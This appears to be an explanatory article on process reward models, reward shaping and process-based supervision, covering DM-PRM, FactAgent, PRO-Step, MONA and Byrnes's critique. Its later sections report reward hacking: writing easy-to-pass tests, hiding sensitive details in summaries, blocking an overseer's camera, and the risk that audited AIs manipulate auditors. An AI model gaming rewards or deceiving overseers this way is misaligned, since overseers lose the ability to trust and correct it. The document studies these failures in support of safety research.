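because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end of every sequence, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That is the same for every solution to a given problem, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: any other kind of addition can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

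The requirement that the potential be zero at the last step is easy to miss. Suppose the potential is a PRM's score and training doesn't set it to zero there. One approach succeeds 50% of the time with a final score of 0.3, and another succeeds 20% of the time with a final score of 0.9. Adding the success rate to the final score gives totals of 0.8 and 1.1, so training favors the approach that succeeds less often.

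### Advantages and Q-functions

A natural choice of potential is $V^\mu(s)$, the value (expected reward) under some reference policy $\mu$. The related quantity $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the agent first takes action $a$ and $\mu$ takes over afterwards. Their difference is the *advantage*,

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s).$$

With $\gamma=1$, the advantage is the expected value of the true reward plus the change in $V^\mu$, so using it as the reward is a case of potential-based shaping. Jia and colleagues prove that a policy's expected sum of advantages equals its expected true reward minus that of $\mu$. Since $\mu$ is fixed, the same policy maximises both the expected sum of advantages and the expected true reward, even if $\mu$ is poor. If the advantages are estimated, the possible loss in true reward grows in proportion to the sequence length and to the square root of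 a coverage coefficient.

Using $Q^\mu$ itself as the step reward can lead to the wrong policy. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, an agent first moves to B or C, which earns no reward, and then chooses between two actions. The rewards for these actions are 1 and 0 at B, and 2/3 and 1/2 at C. The reference policy goes to B and would choose the worse action at both B and C.

| Route, with the better action at the end | True reward | Total of Q-values | Total of advantages |
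|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

The Q-value of going to C includes the 1/2 that the reference policy would collect there. The agent receives this 1/2 as a reward on the way to C and then gets another reward on arrival, so it chooses C and loses a third of a point.

The soft rollout labels in Math-Shepherd are Q-values, since each one estimates the chance of success after a step. If training adds them up as rewards, 20 steps that keep the chance at 0.6 earn 12 points and five such steps earn 3, so a solution can earn more just by being longer. Subtracting the previous step's label from each label gives an estimate of the step's advantage and requires no new rollouts.

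A drawback of shaping is that it doesn't favour sound reasoning among solutions that reach the right answer. Take the solution 9, 18, 12 again and suppose the chance of success is 0.9 at the start, 1/8 after each of the first two steps, and 1 at the end. The advantages are −0.775, 0 and +0.875, so the last step gets the largest reward even though it is an error that happens to give the right answer. The advantages total 0.1, the same as for a solution with no errors. Rewards that preserve the best policy under an answer key, which checks only the final answer, also give no overall preference to correct steps. To favour correct steps for their own sake, a project has to change the objective and give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

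### Why DeepSeek did without

The best-known decision against step rewards came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model whose reinforcement learning relied mainly on rules that checked final answers and format. The report lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The team wrote that a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and that its correctness is hard to determine because automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. They also found that training with a PRM leads to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to get high scores without doing the task well. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process.

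DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for reranking answers and for guided search. It reported no figures for its failed attempts, so it is hard to know how good the PRMs were or how much tuning they received. Its reasons also apply most strongly to mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check and a strong base model often succeeds.

### Step rewards for agents in 2026

Agents that use tools or move through a simulated world fit step rewards better. Each action and the response to it form an obvious step. Outcomes are also less informative, because early in training most attempts fail. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, samples a group of attempts at one task and gives every step of attempt $i$ the same credit,

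$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R$ is the outcome. If the whole group fails, the outcomes are equal and there is nothing to learn about the task.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, report that this happened in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and in 14 of the first 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Their method, DM-PRM, sends the log of each attempt to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. For every step it asks whether the step made progress towards completing the task. The credit for step $k$ becomes

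$$A_{i,k} = A_i + w\,\frac{p_{i,k}-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the model's probability of "yes", $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group, and $w$ is a weight.

The agent was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. On ALFWorld, adding DM-PRM to GRPO raised the success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms the agent had seen in training and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones. On WebShop, the rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. The gains were smaller with GraphGPO, which already gives credit to individual steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same situations. Adding DM-PRM to it raised the success rate from 88.3% to 93.6% in new ALFWorld rooms and from 73.8% to 75.9% on WebShop. Scoring took under 2% of the training time and cost less than $20 per run.

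One of their experiments shows how step rewards can go wrong. They replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave 1 point to every valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which earned points without advancing the task. After 60 rounds of training, its success rate in familiar rooms was 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gaps are large.

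In the other case, the scores were right, but comparing them across different types of step misled the agent. An untrained WebShop agent mostly buys the wrong product, so its purchases deserve lower scores than its searches. Suppose purchases average 0.2, searches average 0.8 and the mean over all steps is 0.5. A fairly good purchase that scores 0.4 is below that mean, so it gets negative credit, and the agent learns to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with other steps of the same type. The same purchase then gets positive credit because it scores 0.2 above the average purchase.

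The paper's title is broader than its evidence, which comes from one small policy and two simulated environments. The added credit isn't potential-based, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it can change what the policy converges to. DM-PRM uses no human step labels, though the team doesn't know what data Jev was trained on.

*FactAgent*, from *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), gets its step rewards from outcomes. The agent searches, writes the facts it finds into a store, and eventually answers. A program groups facts with the same meaning and estimates how often attempts that found each one succeed:

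$$P(C) = \frac{S+0.5}{N+1},$$

where $N$ attempts in the group contain fact $C$ and $S$ of those end correctly. Suppose three of eight attempts succeed, and one fact appears in four attempts, including all three successes. Its estimate is 3.5/5, or 0.70, which is 0.325 above the group's success rate. The potential of a situation is a squashed sum of these differences over the distinct facts in the store, and each step earns the change in potential. Storing the same fact twice in different words earns nothing.

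These estimates are rough because the groups are small. A fact that appears in only one attempt, which happens to succeed, scores 1.5/2, or 0.75. That is higher than the score of the fact that appeared in all three successes. A fact can also get credit for appearing in the same attempts as a useful one.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, FactAgent answered 51.2% of questions with an exact match across seven test sets, compared with 40.5% when it was trained on outcomes alone. The difference was largest on questions that require several facts, where the scores were 45.8% and 31.4%. Part of the difference may come from FactAgent's unusual workflow, which the model seems to learn poorly from outcome rewards. Search-R1, an agent that also learns from outcomes but has a more ordinary workflow, reached 43.2%.

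The FactAgent paper says its shaping preserves the best policy, but the 1999 theorem that guarantees this doesn't cover the paper's formulas. The potential isn't zero at the end of an attempt, so the attempt keeps the points for its facts even if its answer is wrong. Training also rewards each step only for its own change in potential and passes a fifth of that reward back to the search that found the fact. These choices may well help learning anyway.

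*PRO-Step* turns step judgements into preferences between alternative next steps. The language model QwQ-32B judged whether the steps in 31,728 search runs were logical and supported by the retrieved documents, and its verdicts were used to train a PRM. The PRM then guided a tree search. Two possible next steps from the same point became a training pair if their values differed clearly. The pairs were used for DPO, a method that makes the better item of a pair more likely. Because both steps in a pair follow the same beginning, a long run gains no advantage from collecting rewards over more steps. A step's value also included the quality of the final answers reached from it.

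The resulting agent averaged 34.5% exact matches on five test sets, compared with 32.7% without the PRM's outputs. The way training used the data made a larger difference. Imitating the better steps gave 30.2%, and a method that treated each step's label separately gave 28.0%.

| Method | Source of the step labels | Human step labels in training | Without step labels | With step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
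| DM-PRM with GRPO, ALFWorld, new rooms | A general decision model | None | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| DM-PRM with GRPO, WebShop | A general decision model | None | 59.1% | 72.2% |
| FactAgent, seven question sets | Outcomes of the group | None | 40.5% | 51.2% |
| PRO-Step, five question sets | QwQ-32B | None | 32.7% | 34.5% |

Other projects also avoid human labels. *STAMP* (2026) notes that open-web search has no standard labels for intermediate actions and that the web keeps changing. *SeekJudge* (2026) trains agents to operate computers and uses human step labels only in its test benchmark, where labellers counted a detour as correct if the agent recovered.

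The designs differ in how they treat extra steps. *EG-GRPO* (2026) credits each piece of evidence only when the agent first finds it. *ABSeeker* (2026) gives every step a base score of 1.0 so that reasonable exploration isn't penalised, and one step in its examples gets another 0.8 for discovering a correct clue. If training added up these scores, the base score alone would reward the agent for continuing to search.

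### The oversight argument

All of these agent methods use step rewards to improve final results, and most also use those results to help judge the steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, argued for the opposite in an earlier case for process supervision, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They proposed that people judge steps on their merits, so that training doesn't need to use outcomes at all.

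Their first reason is that many important tasks have no usable outcomes. For example, nobody can train a model on thousands of thirty-year forecasts and wait to see which come true. Their second reason is that a system that learns from measured outcomes has an incentive to game the measurement. A capable enough system might tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that is easier than producing the result people wanted.

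Stuhlmüller and Byun model their approach on ordinary engineering. Engineers had no record of earlier telescopes like the James Webb Space Telescope, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. A literature review can likewise be divided into steps: clarifying the question, listing candidate papers, checking each one for relevance and risk of bias, and combining what remains. Stuhlmüller and Byun want to train a separate model for each step, using human demonstrations or feedback for that step alone. Training the whole chain on one final score would give the parts new roles that people couldn't infer from their names.

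In a related claim, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2023 that process supervision directly rewards a chain of reasoning that people endorse. Safety methods often reduce performance, a loss known as the *alignment tax*. Since their PRM selected better answers than their ORM, they suggested that process supervision might have a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves performance. They didn't train a policy on step rewards to test this.

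### MONA

Google DeepMind has tested the safety claim more directly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for step $t$ includes everything that follows from it. In MONA it stops at the step itself:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T, \qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. The overseer may look far ahead, but the agent receives no reward for what actually happens later. It therefore has no incentive to set up a trick at step 3 that pays off at step 10, unless the overseer approves of step 3.

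The researchers built three tasks in which such multi-step tricks increase the reward. In one, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that are easy to pass. In another, a model summarises a loan application without the applicant's sensitive details and then decides on the loan. Under ordinary training, it learned to hide those details in the wording of the summary. In the third, an agent in a grid world is supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. MONA prevented the trick in all three tasks without the overseer having to detect it.

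The same mechanism explains why MONA can reduce performance. Suppose preparatory step X leads to a measured reward of 1, but the overseer can't see its use and gives it 0.2. Step Y leads to 0.6, and the overseer gives it 0.6. Ordinary training reinforces X, while MONA reinforces Y. This avoids a hack if X works by covering the camera, but it loses 0.4 of real performance if X is a good idea that the overseer failed to understand. The overseer can't tell these cases apart, so MONA treats them the same way. The three tasks are small and were designed to contain a hack, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how large the loss would be in useful work.

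DM-PRM partly resembles MONA in that its added term credits each step only for its own score. But the decision model has access to the attempt's outcome, and the agent still receives the outcome reward. Both let later results shape the training of earlier steps, which MONA rules out.

### Can people judge the steps?

Approval protects against bad steps only if the overseer can recognise them. An annotator who rejects obvious mistakes but accepts persuasive ones teaches the policy to be persuasive. PRO-Step reports a similar problem with models as judges. Two existing PRMs, one for mathematics and one for many subjects, selected worse search runs as the number of candidates grew to 128, often doing worse than a majority vote. PRO-Step's explanation is that the PRMs assessed whether the reasoning was coherent, not whether the documents supported it, so they gave high scores to plausible fabrications.

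The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined the oversight case in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). He imagines an AI that designs cheaper sensors for cars. It thinks, prints a proposed step, and then carries it out. People audit a random sample of the printouts. Byrnes objects that the auditors can't see the thinking behind what the AI prints. He also expects the audits to push the AI toward more elaborate explanations, then subtle manipulation, and then disinformation wherever the auditors can't check. More generally, pressure on visible reasoning can make that reasoning a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

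Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk whose version of the proposal Byrnes was discussing, replied that an AI that makes its next step look better than it is will waste money and mislead people, but that this isn't the kind of habit that leads to a loss of control. He argued that training never rewards such an AI for what its actions achieve in the world, so it never learns that acquiring money or influence is useful. Byrnes accepts this and concludes that the method, which he now equates with MONA, does solve the problem of training that reinforces such behaviour.

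He doesn't think it solves the problem of an AI picking up goals by accident. Predicting what an auditor will approve involves predicting the future, so the AI may come to care about events beyond its next printout. As long as those goals also help it pass audits, training on each step will strengthen them. They could cause harm later, when the AI wants something an auditor would reject, and a bad mark would come too late to prevent it.

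Raters may also lack the skill to judge a step. Stuhlmüller and Byun would give them AI tools and divide the work until each piece is small enough for someone to check. That works for a literature review, but it is less clear how to divide a decision such as which research direction to pursue, because the merit of the choice depends on everything the researcher has learned so far. Byrnes similarly argues that if a step makes sense only to someone who knows the whole project, an auditor may have to redo much of the project to judge it, or else the AI will learn to avoid such steps.

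For this reason Byrnes expects the alignment tax to be very high for AI that can carry out major projects on its own, although he thought it might be zero or negative for the systems of 2023. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones. They hope for systems trained mostly by process supervision, with outcomes used to adjust only small parts.

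One commenter on Ought's essay argued instead that, because human attention is scarce, people might do more good by improving how they specify the desired outcome than by supervising complicated procedures. That may be true where a good measure of the outcome exists, but it doesn't help with a thirty-year forecast, because even a perfectly specified outcome would arrive decades too late to train on.
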